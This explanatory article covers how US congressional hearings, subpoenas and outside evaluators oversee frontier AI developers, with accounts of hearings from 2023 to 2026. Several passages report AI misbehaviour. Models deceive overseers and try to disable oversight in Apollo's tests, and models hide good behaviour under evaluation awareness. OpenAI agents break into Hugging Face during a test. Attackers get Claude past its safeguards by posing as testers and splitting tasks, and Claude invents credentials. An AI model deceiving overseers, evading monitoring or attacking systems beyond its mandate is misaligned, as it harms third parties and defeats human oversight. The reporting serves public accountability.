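# Legislative hearings as oversight of frontier AI developers and external evaluators

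## How a hearing gathers evidence and who the external evaluators are

A legislative hearing is a formal meeting at which a committee of lawmakers takes testimony from witnesses and questions them, usually in public. Legislatures hold hearings to prepare new laws, examine how existing laws work and investigate particular events. Since 2023, committees of the US Congress have questioned frontier AI developers at hearings. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Other legislatures, including the UK Parliament, question the same companies under different rules.

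Committees have few ways to test an AI model themselves, so most of what they learn about its behaviour comes from the developer, its former employees, or external evaluators. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or investigate its conduct. They have technical staff, but they see only what the developer agrees to show them, whereas a committee can compel a company to hand over documents but may not have the staff to interpret them.

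### From invitation to published record

The committee chair, who belongs to the chamber's majority party, chooses the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses. The minority party can usually invite at least one. Most witnesses are invited and may decline. Before the hearing, each witness normally submits written testimony, which can run to many pages and include footnotes and data.

*The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the printed record of a typical hearing, held by the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 5 June 2025. The hearing covered the government's own use of AI, and no frontier developer sent a witness. Five people testified under oath: the head of a policy group, the head of an AI company, the founder of a fraud-detection startup, a think-tank researcher, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, whom the Democratic minority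 had invited. Representative Nancy Mace, who presided, asked them to keep their spoken statements to five minutes and told them that their written statements would appear in full in the record.

Members then questioned the witnesses for five minutes each. One member asked all five witnesses, yes or no, whether the United States must have "AI dominance". Four said yes. Schneier said no, adding only that "I do not think it works that way anymore", and the member moved on. Another member gave a speech and asked nothing. Representative Ayanna Pressley had a more productive exchange when she asked Schneier which official or agency was responsible for preventing civil-rights violations in the executive branch's use of AI. He did not believe there was one, but this was only one expert's belief, and the committee had no time left to check it. Five-minute turns suit questions about a witness's position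 much better than questions about how a system works, where the second or third follow-up often matters most.

Members can also place documents in the record, normally by asking for unanimous consent. The index for 5 June lists news articles, company statements, a photograph of the committee room and a report by the evaluator Apollo Research, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, which Representative Scott Perry submitted. Entry in the record makes a document easier to find and cite, but does not mean that anyone questioned the people who wrote it or that the committee agreed with it.

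After the hearing, members had five legislative days to submit questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing. These questions are probably a committee's best opportunity to get numbers, dates and technical detail from a company, since the witness can consult colleagues before replying, though the company's lawyers can also review every word. Three members sent seven sets of questions. The printed volume lists them as documents that "may be available upon request" but includes neither the questions nor the answers.

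### The oath, the subpoena and contempt

Some committees swear in every witness, while many leave the decision to the chair. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and their aides, describes the criminal laws on false testimony and obstruction. A witness under oath who wilfully gives false testimony on a material matter commits perjury, provided a quorum of the committee is present at the time, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. A separate statute covers wilfully false statements made without an oath in any investigation or review under a committee's authority, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. It appears to extend to interviews with committee staff. A third law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a congressional inquiry, for instance by concealing or destroying documents.

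Congress cannot bring these charges itself, so a committee refers the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. An executive does not break these laws by answering a slightly different question from the one a senator asked, or by making a sincere forecast that turns out wrong. A hearing also lacks a trial's means of exposing errors. A witness has no right to cross-examine other witnesses or to present evidence, and under House rules a witness's lawyer may advise only on constitutional rights. If two witnesses contradict each other, the members have to notice and pursue it.

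A subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. All standing committees of both chambers can issue one, though they generally ask first and get much of what they want voluntarily. A company that objects usually cannot sue to block a subpoena. It has to refuse to comply, then defend its refusal when Congress tries to enforce the order. But when a committee subpoenas records from a third party, courts have sometimes let the person whose interests are at stake sue to block compliance. A developer might therefore be able to sue over a subpoena to an evaluator that held its data.

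Congress has three ways to enforce a subpoena:

- **Criminal contempt.** The House or Senate refers the witness to a federal prosecutor. Conviction carries a fine and up to a year in prison, but it does not necessarily produce the documents. Prosecution also depends on the executive branch. Congress held four people in contempt for defying deposition subpoenas from the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and prosecutors took two of them to trial and won convictions.
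- **Civil enforcement.** A committee asks a federal court to order compliance, and a witness who still refuses risks contempt of court. The Senate has a statute for this purpose. In 2016 its investigations subcommittee won such a case against Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising website Backpage. The House has no equivalent statute and has had to argue in court for its right to sue.
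- **Inherent contempt.** Either chamber can order its own officer, the Sergeant at Arms, to arrest and detain a witness. Neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

The courts can be slow. The House sued in 2019 for the testimony of Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, and the parties settled in May 2021 on a closed-door interview. That case was probably harder than a dispute with a company would be, because it involved the presidency, but a frontier developer can replace its models several times in two years.

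Witnesses keep their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, but a corporation cannot claim this right. An executive could therefore refuse to answer questions about an incident, but the company would still have to produce its records.

### The constitutional basis and its limits

The US Constitution does not explicitly give Congress the power to investigate, but the Supreme Court has derived it from the power to legislate, reasoning that lawmakers need information to make laws. The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was examining why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil-lease scandal, and Daugherty's brother, a private citizen, refused to testify. A lower court held that the Senate was in effect putting the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that it was enough that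 Congress could legislate on the subject and that the information would help it do so. Later decisions added that an inquiry need not have a predictable result and that courts should not examine the motives of committee members.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel answers. John Watkins, a union organiser, had refused to tell the House Un-American Activities Committee about former associates. The Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions bore on the subject under inquiry, and it said Congress has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure". A chair's opening statement at an investigative hearing matters legally partly because it helps define the subject, and therefore which questions are pertinent.

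In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), congressional committees had subpoenaed President Trump's banks and accounting firm for personal financial records. The Supreme Court set a stricter test for such subpoenas, under which judges consider, among other things, whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena is broader than necessary. The Court also repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena for law enforcement. The Congressional Research Service interprets the stricter test as specific to presidents, which would leave companies under the older, looser test.

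A committee asking how a developer contains its AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) should therefore have little trouble showing a legislative purpose. Congress can regulate this activity, and two members have introduced a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let the government intervene when advanced models escape human control, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). A committee whose only aim was to decide whether a company had broken the law would have a weaker case.

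### Trade secrets

Developers have commercial reasons to keep training methods, security arrangements and unreleased models confidential. They can ask Congress to handle trade secrets carefully, but they have no clear right to withhold them. The federal Trade Secrets Act forbids government officers and employees to disclose confidential business information without authorisation, but the Congressional Research Service finds no sign in the Act's legislative history that it was meant to apply to Congress.

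The courts have taken a similar view of business secrets held by government agencies. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), companies objected that the commission might release their secrets. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., restated its earlier holding that the commission may not deny Congress confidential documents, including those containing trade secrets. Giving documents to Congress did not count as the public disclosure that the commission's statute forbade. If the same reasoning applies to other agencies, a developer that gives test results to a government institute should expect that a committee could ask for them.

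In practice, committees and companies mostly negotiate over how to handle confidential material. A committee can accept redactions, hear testimony in closed session, or issue a "friendly subpoena", which gives a willing company legal cover to hand over material it has promised to keep private. Information from a closed session normally becomes public only if a majority of the committee votes to release it. In *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries*, the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to prepare before any inquiry arrives by marking proprietary information clearly, treating it consistently as nonpublic and limiting who can see it. These steps strengthen a company's case for confidential treatment, but the committee decides whether to grant it.

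Whether committees must respect attorney-client privilege is less settled. Committees have long held that they may accept or reject a claim of privilege as they see fit. In *Mazars*, the Supreme Court suggested in passing that people who receive subpoenas keep the privilege, but lawyers disagree about what that remark means. The question could matter if a developer had its lawyers investigate an incident internally.

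### Majority control and the minority's options

The majority party controls subpoenas because it supplies the chair and has the votes. Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Senate rules protect the minority more. Only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair act without the ranking member's consent. On other Senate committees, a chair who cannot get that consent generally needs a vote.

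Members of the minority can move for a subpoena themselves, but the majority tends to block the motion, as it did at the hearing of 5 June 2025. Stephen Lynch, the senior Democrat present, used an opening statement to move that the committee subpoena Elon Musk. Few Republicans were in the room. One of them moved to table the motion, which disposes of it without debate. More than eleven minutes passed before the clerk called the roll, while Democrats protested and more Republicans arrived. The motion to table passed by 21 votes to 19.

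*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) surveys the minority party's other options and argues that it need not choose between obstructing everything and doing nothing. Its members can invite witnesses, request studies from the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), work with whistleblowers, hold unofficial public events and publish minority reports. Senators can also delay other business to gain leverage. Some tools apply only to government bodies. For example, one statute lets seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an executive agency. They could use it to ask a federal institute about its tests of an AI model, but not to ask the developer. To get information from a private company, a minority member depends largely on persuasion, publicity and people willing to talk.

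### Letters, interviews, briefings and private meetings

Public hearings are a small part of how Congress gathers information. The Congressional Research Service calls informal and voluntary contacts the "unseen but predominant" components of congressional investigations. Hearings and these contacts differ in ways that affect how far an answer can be relied on.

| Channel | Can Congress compel it? | Oath | What the public normally sees |
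|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Yes, by subpoena | Often | Testimony, questions and answers |
| Deposition (formal questioning, often by committee lawyers) | Yes, where the committee has authority | Yes | Nothing, unless the committee releases the transcript |
| Staff interview | No | Usually none | Nothing, unless the committee releases an account |
| Letter from a committee or member | No | None | The letter and the reply, if either side publishes them |
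| Closed briefing | Rarely | Usually none | At most a general statement |
| Private meeting | No | None | Whatever the participants tell reporters |

Private depositions and staff interviews can last for hours, allow proper follow-up and let investigators check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. Witnesses may also speak more candidly without cameras. A closed briefing can cover security flaws that would be dangerous to describe openly. However, outsiders cannot check what the company told the committee, and may never learn that it provided any information.

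Private meetings leave the smallest record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Washington in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported on 22 July that Altman also planned to use the trip to brief the administration and lawmakers on upcoming models. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was to host Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plan but would not give the agenda, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026).

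Altman met several other senators on 29 July, but his talks with Warner were still only scheduled when The American Bazaar reported on the visit the next day. Altman said that the hack had come up "a little bit". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) noted that he also told reporters he supported federal AI legislation. The senators may have learned much more, but if so, it is not in any record that colleagues, evaluators or the public could compare with later statements. Altman did not appear at the Senate's public hearing on AI agent attacks that September.

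### The external evaluators

In 1984, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, while in "fire alarm" oversight it relies on citizens and interest groups to watch for problems and alert it. They were writing about government agencies, but Congress's dependence on outside evaluators of AI looks much like fire alarm oversight. Five organisations come up most often.

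**METR** (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. It studies whether AI agents can act autonomously in ways that might be dangerous, and is best known for estimating the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

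**Apollo Research**, which started in London in 2023, tests models for deception and "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend. The report in the June 2025 hearing record described tests in which several leading models sometimes deceived their overseers or tried to disable oversight when this served a goal they had been given. Philanthropic grants paid for Apollo's early work, and it has worked with developers to test unreleased models.

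**Redwood Research**, another Berkeley nonprofit, is more a research group than a testing service. It did much of the work on "AI control", the study of how a developer could use a model safely even if the model were trying to cause harm, for example by having a second model monitor it. Its money has come mainly from philanthropic grants, and the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has been a major donor.

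**The UK AI Security Institute** is a taxpayer-funded part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests models before and after release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and examines how well safeguards work.

**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI) is a federally funded part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests American and foreign models, with an emphasis on national security, and develops measurement standards. As a federal body, it is also subject to congressional oversight.

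### Forms of access

How much an evaluator can tell a legislature depends heavily on what the developer lets it see. The simplest form of access is the public model, which an evaluator can test as any customer could. The evaluator needs no permission beyond the ordinary terms of use, so the developer has little influence over the findings. But the tests come after release, and the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

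Developers also offer some evaluators access to an unreleased model, often for a few days or weeks before launch. They may include a version without the usual safeguards, or the model's full written reasoning. The reasoning can be important because it may show evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave well because it has detected the test, and its final answer often won't reveal this.

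Still deeper access covers the company as well as the model. An evaluator may read internal documents, interview employees or examine agent transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, actions and results during a run. Some of this material is too sensitive to leave the company, so the evaluator's staff may work on the developer's premises or on its computers. Only this form of access lets an evaluator do much to check how a company uses and monitors its models internally, and it also depends most on the company's cooperation.

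The developer sets the access terms, which cover how long the evaluator has, where it works, which models and data it sees, and what it may publish. The nonprofits have no legal power to demand better terms, and the two government institutes have worked largely through voluntary agreements. For a legislator reading an evaluator's report, the access terms are worth checking before the findings, because finding no evidence of a problem means much less after three days with a finished model than after several weeks with the company's internal records.

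## Company witnesses and former employees before Congress, 2023 to June 2026

Until 2026, Congress had little evidence from external evaluators about what happened inside frontier developers. It relied mostly on the companies' executives and on people who had left the companies. Four hearings between May 2023 and June 2026 drew on one or both groups. A fifth hearing, in May 2025, is relevant mainly because OpenAI's Sam Altman answered a question similar to one he had answered two years earlier.

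### Altman in May 2023 and May 2025

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. The committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the hearing began on friendly terms. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who presided, played a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He praised Altman for drawing attention to the technology's dangers, and said that the law should require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, and give independent researchers access. He then swore in the witnesses, as is the committee's custom.

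Altman suggested that the government combine licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked which rules the witnesses would adopt, Altman gave an unusually concrete answer:

- **Licensing.** A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence.
- **Safety standards.** Models would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities, for example whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
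- **Independent audits.** Experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether a model met the standards.

Montgomery disagreed about the agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Marcus wanted a new agency too.

The hearing produced more proposals than facts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for more than six months, but the company had already described that period of safety work when it released the model in March. Altman also testified under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which was firmer than a remark he had made at a public event in April.

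Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. In December 2024, he said at a *New York Times* event that he had held indirect stakes through investment funds. His answer to Kennedy was defensible because the stakes were small and he owned no shares directly, but a follow-up question about indirect holdings would have given the senators a more complete picture.

Four senators sent Altman written questions afterwards. The printed volume includes his answers, unlike the House volume of June 2025. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a legislative framework that included a licensing regime run by an independent body. Congress has not enacted it.

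When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Republicans controlled the chamber and the subject had changed. The Commerce Committee called its hearing "Winning the AI Race". Altman appeared with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the chairman, Ted Cruz, opens by criticising President Biden's executive order on AI for "laying the groundwork for audits, for risk assessments, and regulatory certifications", although Altman had asked for independent audits two years earlier.

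Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style process in which the government had to approve AI in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The forecaster Peter Wildeford compared this answer with the 2023 licensing proposal and asked what had changed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Wildeford in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

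The contradiction is only partial. Cruz framed his question with the word "heavy-handed" and a comparison to Europe, and a person could favour licences for a few very capable models while opposing prior approval for AI in general. Still, licensing of powerful models by an agency that can revoke the licence is a form of government approval, and Altman did not volunteer that he supported a narrower version.

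Altman's answer to Senator Maria Cantwell is harder to attribute to the wording. She asked all four executives whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support the development of standards, and the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Lima-Strong also saw a notable shift in the stance of Altman and some other industry leaders (*Transcript*, 2025).

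Altman's testimony doesn't show whether he changed his mind about regulation or adjusted to a new majority and to OpenAI's growing commercial interests. Both answers were opinions, so neither could be false in the sense required for perjury. But he gave them publicly and on the record, so anyone can now ask him to reconcile them. Nine senators sent him further written questions, and the record contains his replies. In his opening statement, Cruz announced a bill that would let companies test AI products under relaxed rules, and he introduced it that September.

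### Former insiders in September 2024

Between Altman's two appearances, Blumenthal and Hawley invited four witnesses who no longer represented a company to "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", held on 17 September 2024. Helen Toner had voted to remove Altman as a member of OpenAI's board in November 2023 and left when he returned. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years before resigning in February 2024. David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI and election-related problems at Meta, and Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her in 2021.

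Toner said the biggest gap between insiders and the public concerned artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as capable as a human. Policymakers tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treated it as a serious goal. Many of their staff thought they might reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three. Her testimony is good evidence of what people inside the companies believed, but much weaker evidence of when such systems would arrive, because those people had chosen to work on the problem and many held stock whose value depended on it.

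Saunders made the most specific factual claim of the day, testifying that for long periods at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. No executive had told Congress anything like this. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigour, and that he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. He pointed out that OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which OpenAI had itself reported when it released the model five days earlier.

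Harris told the senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth, and Mitchell criticised incentives that reward researchers more for launching products than for anticipating their effects. Both spoke from direct experience, though at companies other than OpenAI and partly in earlier years. Former insiders' knowledge is generally out of date. Toner's direct knowledge of OpenAI ended ten months before the hearing, and Saunders's ended seven months before. OpenAI could have fixed any number of the flaws Saunders described by the time he testified, and the subcommittee would have needed the company's access logs and security reviews to find out.

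Former employees may also leave because they disagree with their employer, so they are not a representative sample of staff. This is a reason to corroborate their testimony rather than discount it. Saunders's claim about access controls was specific enough that OpenAI could have refuted it with records if it was wrong.

Confidentiality agreements limited what Congress could learn from current and former employees. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to disclose the promise. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other terms in OpenAI's agreements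 could discourage staff from speaking to regulators.

Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had explained the wider problem in an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal conduct because Congress had not regulated them. An employee who revealed weak security or a rushed safety test might therefore have breached a contract and had no statute to protect them.

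Former staff who never promised not to criticise a company usually still have to protect its trade secrets, and former directors have a duty to keep board business confidential. This probably helps explain why Saunders described a type of vulnerability and roughly how long it lasted without identifying the flaws, though ordinary security caution could also explain it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a witness has left out. A committee that wanted the detail could have used a closed session and a friendly subpoena.

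In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan bill to protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers, including those that break no existing law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, would testify in September 2026.

### Anthropic's account of its own incident in December 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that had used Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. Anthropic attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to the report, the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. They got Claude to take part by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

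Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The company said it detected the activity in September, then banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities.

The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, but Logan Graham appeared instead, before two of the committee's subcommittees on 17 December 2025. Graham led the company's frontier red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and was probably the better witness for technical questions. Representatives of Google, the encryption company Quantum Xchange and the investment firm Seven Hill Ventures testified with him.

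Anthropic was the main source on nearly every important point. It had the record of what the attackers typed and what Claude did, which no other witness could have seen. It could see less of what happened inside the victims' networks, and the public could not check its attribution of the attack to China. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical indicators that defenders normally use to recognise an attacker. The first version of Anthropic's account also said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which the company had to correct to thousands in total, often several per second.

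Anthropic's admission that attackers had fooled its safeguards makes the core of the story credible, since companies rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves. But the report also served Anthropic's interests by presenting the company as vigilant and Claude as powerful, and by arguing that defenders needed models like it. The estimate of 80 to 90 percent deserves more caution than the admission because it depends on how one counts the work, and only Anthropic could count it.

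Graham used the hearing partly to ask for "good and quick and sensitive channels" through which companies could tell the government about new AI threats, as Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) reported. He also asked for ways for companies to share information with one another. Google's Royal Hansen wanted more security standards across the industry. These ideas are reasonable, but they don't address whether Anthropic should have caught the campaign sooner.

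Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, called the session "such an exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts". Members who are not experts need someone other than the company to explain which claims are well supported, but none of the four witnesses had investigated the incident independently. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested forming a working group with industry. By June 2026 his committee had held further hearings, round tables and briefings with AI developers and security companies, and had opened a joint investigation into Chinese AI models with the House's select committee on China.

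### Four kinds of witness in June 2026

Ogles chaired the hearing of 4 June 2026 on frontier models, AI agents and cybersecurity. Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for early government access to the models. Ogles swore in the four witnesses, who had very different vantage points. Hendrix (2026) published a transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The witnesses' longer written statements show where their evidence came from.

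**Google** sent Sandra Joyce, the head of its threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers and their methods. Her written statement, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), described criminals who had used an AI model to help find and exploit a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They had planned to exploit it on a large scale, but Google worked with the maker to fix it first. Her team had also seen a suspected Chinese group use AI agents against Asian technology firms, and a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits.

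Joyce separated what Google had observed from what she inferred, which helps a committee see which claims to ask for evidence on. The criminal case was the only confirmed example Google had seen of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. She inferred from that case, and from what her team knew of state-backed hackers, that governments were doing similar research and that other such exploits were already in use. In her statement, she did not name the model the criminals had used or explain how Google knew that AI was involved, and she cited the company's own blog for the campaign.

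Joyce had first-hand knowledge of attackers but was less well placed to testify about Google's own models. Her statement included several pages on Google's security products and its four-step plan for automated defence, but no results from testing the models. She may be right that frontier models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", but she gave no data to support the claim, and Google sells such models.

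The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit funded by its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a private channel through which they share information about threats and dangerous capabilities, so its director, Chris Meserole, in principle had a wider view than any other witness. But *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) drew largely on public documents. He cited Anthropic's own report on its Mythos model for the claim that the model had completed every task in a well-known hacking benchmark. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, he cited a more independent source, an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

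His main argument was that recent advances should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93 percent for Mythos. The forecast was fairly good, but the benchmark measures how well a model repairs software, not how well it attacks it.

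For attacks, Meserole cited three results: an AI agent found one flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, a Berkeley team found 15 previously unknown flaws in spring 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer. The teams used different tools and targets, so these figures are better evidence of the direction of his trend than of its speed.

Meserole said that he would not advocate particular policies, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying. But his statement recommended strengthening existing voluntary channels rather than creating new ones, and it asked for clarity about when information that companies give to agencies might become public. These are policy preferences that suit the Forum's members, though they may well be good ideas.

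**Corridor**, which sells tools for securing AI-written code, sent its chief executive, Jack Cable. His first-hand evidence came from the company's customers. Corridor had found vulnerabilities in 13 percent of code changes written by agents, and said that giving an agent the right security context during planning cut vulnerabilities by 60 percent. Both figures could be accurate, but Corridor's customers may not be typical, and the second figure describes the benefit of something the company sells. Cable also cited outside figures. For example, he said that software makers had fixed only 6 percent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos, a figure that came from Anthropic's data. He had also worked at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so he knew first-hand how the government promotes secure software.

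The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that gets less than five percent of its funding from corporate sponsors, had the least access to AI companies and the least financial stake in them. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), by the group's analyst, relied on press reports, academic work, government documents and the group's long experience of surveillance litigation. Guariglia could not say first-hand how agencies use AI models, and this was part of his complaint. He argued that excessive classification and broad protection for vendors' commercial information keep errors from the public and obstruct congressional oversight. He urged members of Congress to demand more access for themselves.

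In their opening statements, Joyce and Meserole described AI attacks as something that criminals and foreign states do with models. Neither discussed whether a developer's own agents might attack another company without anyone intending it. OpenAI's agents did so the following month, in the Hugging Face incident. The witnesses could not fairly have been expected to predict that event, but a committee learns mostly about the risks its witnesses are paid to study. Ogles's stated priority after the hearing was for the subcommittee to watch how CISA carried out its part of the president's order.

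### The value of company testimony and the contrast with Jensen Huang

A company's testimony is most useful when it commits the witness to something others can check later. Altman's support for independent audits, for example, did not bind OpenAI, but anyone assessing how much access the company gives external evaluators can hold it to a standard its chief executive proposed. Admissions against a company's interest, such as Anthropic's about Claude's role in the espionage campaign, are also valuable because a committee can usually accept them and concentrate on the surrounding details.

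Testimony works badly when only the company can see the facts the committee needs. An executive can answer truthfully but select the favourable facts, or may not know the unfavourable ones. Members who don't know what records exist will struggle to ask for them. None of the AI developers' witnesses at these hearings faced the kind of questioning that Nvidia's Jensen Huang did in December 2026. Many frontier models run on Nvidia's chips, but that dispute was about exports to China, not model behaviour.

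Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed to testify after House Republicans threatened a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify*. Lawmakers wanted to know how restricted Nvidia chips had reached China and what the company knew about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for possible export violations.

On 1 December, two House committees questioned Huang under oath in private for about 12 hours. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling, but had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) also reported that Huang said in his prepared statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". That phrase makes a false statement much harder to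 prove, because an investigator has to show what the witness knew as well as what happened.

Two days later Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Senator Pete Ricketts told Huang that he did not believe a word he said and called for subpoenas to Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used if Lutnick did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Scott told Huang that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

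In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors. After the hearing, she said that he had also lied in his testimony and that she was considering a criminal referral, according to *Warren eyeing criminal referral for Huang after Senate hearing* (Parks, 2026). She told a television reporter that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would start the process with her colleagues, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026).

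This remains an accusation. Nvidia defended the testimony, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) quoted Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, as saying Huang had told the House committees that federal investigators had not questioned anyone at Nvidia. If so, the official's statement carries less weight. Any referral would go to the Justice Department. Meeks, who expected to chair his committee from January, promised more hearings.

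The Huang sessions were angrier than any of the AI hearings, and some of the anger was political theatre. They were also more productive in one respect, because Huang's long private interview and public testimony drew out facts about smuggling, the White House's efforts to have him reinstated after he briefly resigned, and how little the government had asked Nvidia. It probably helped that the sessions had more time and a threatened subpoena behind them, and that the questions concerned past events rather than forecasts or preferred policies.

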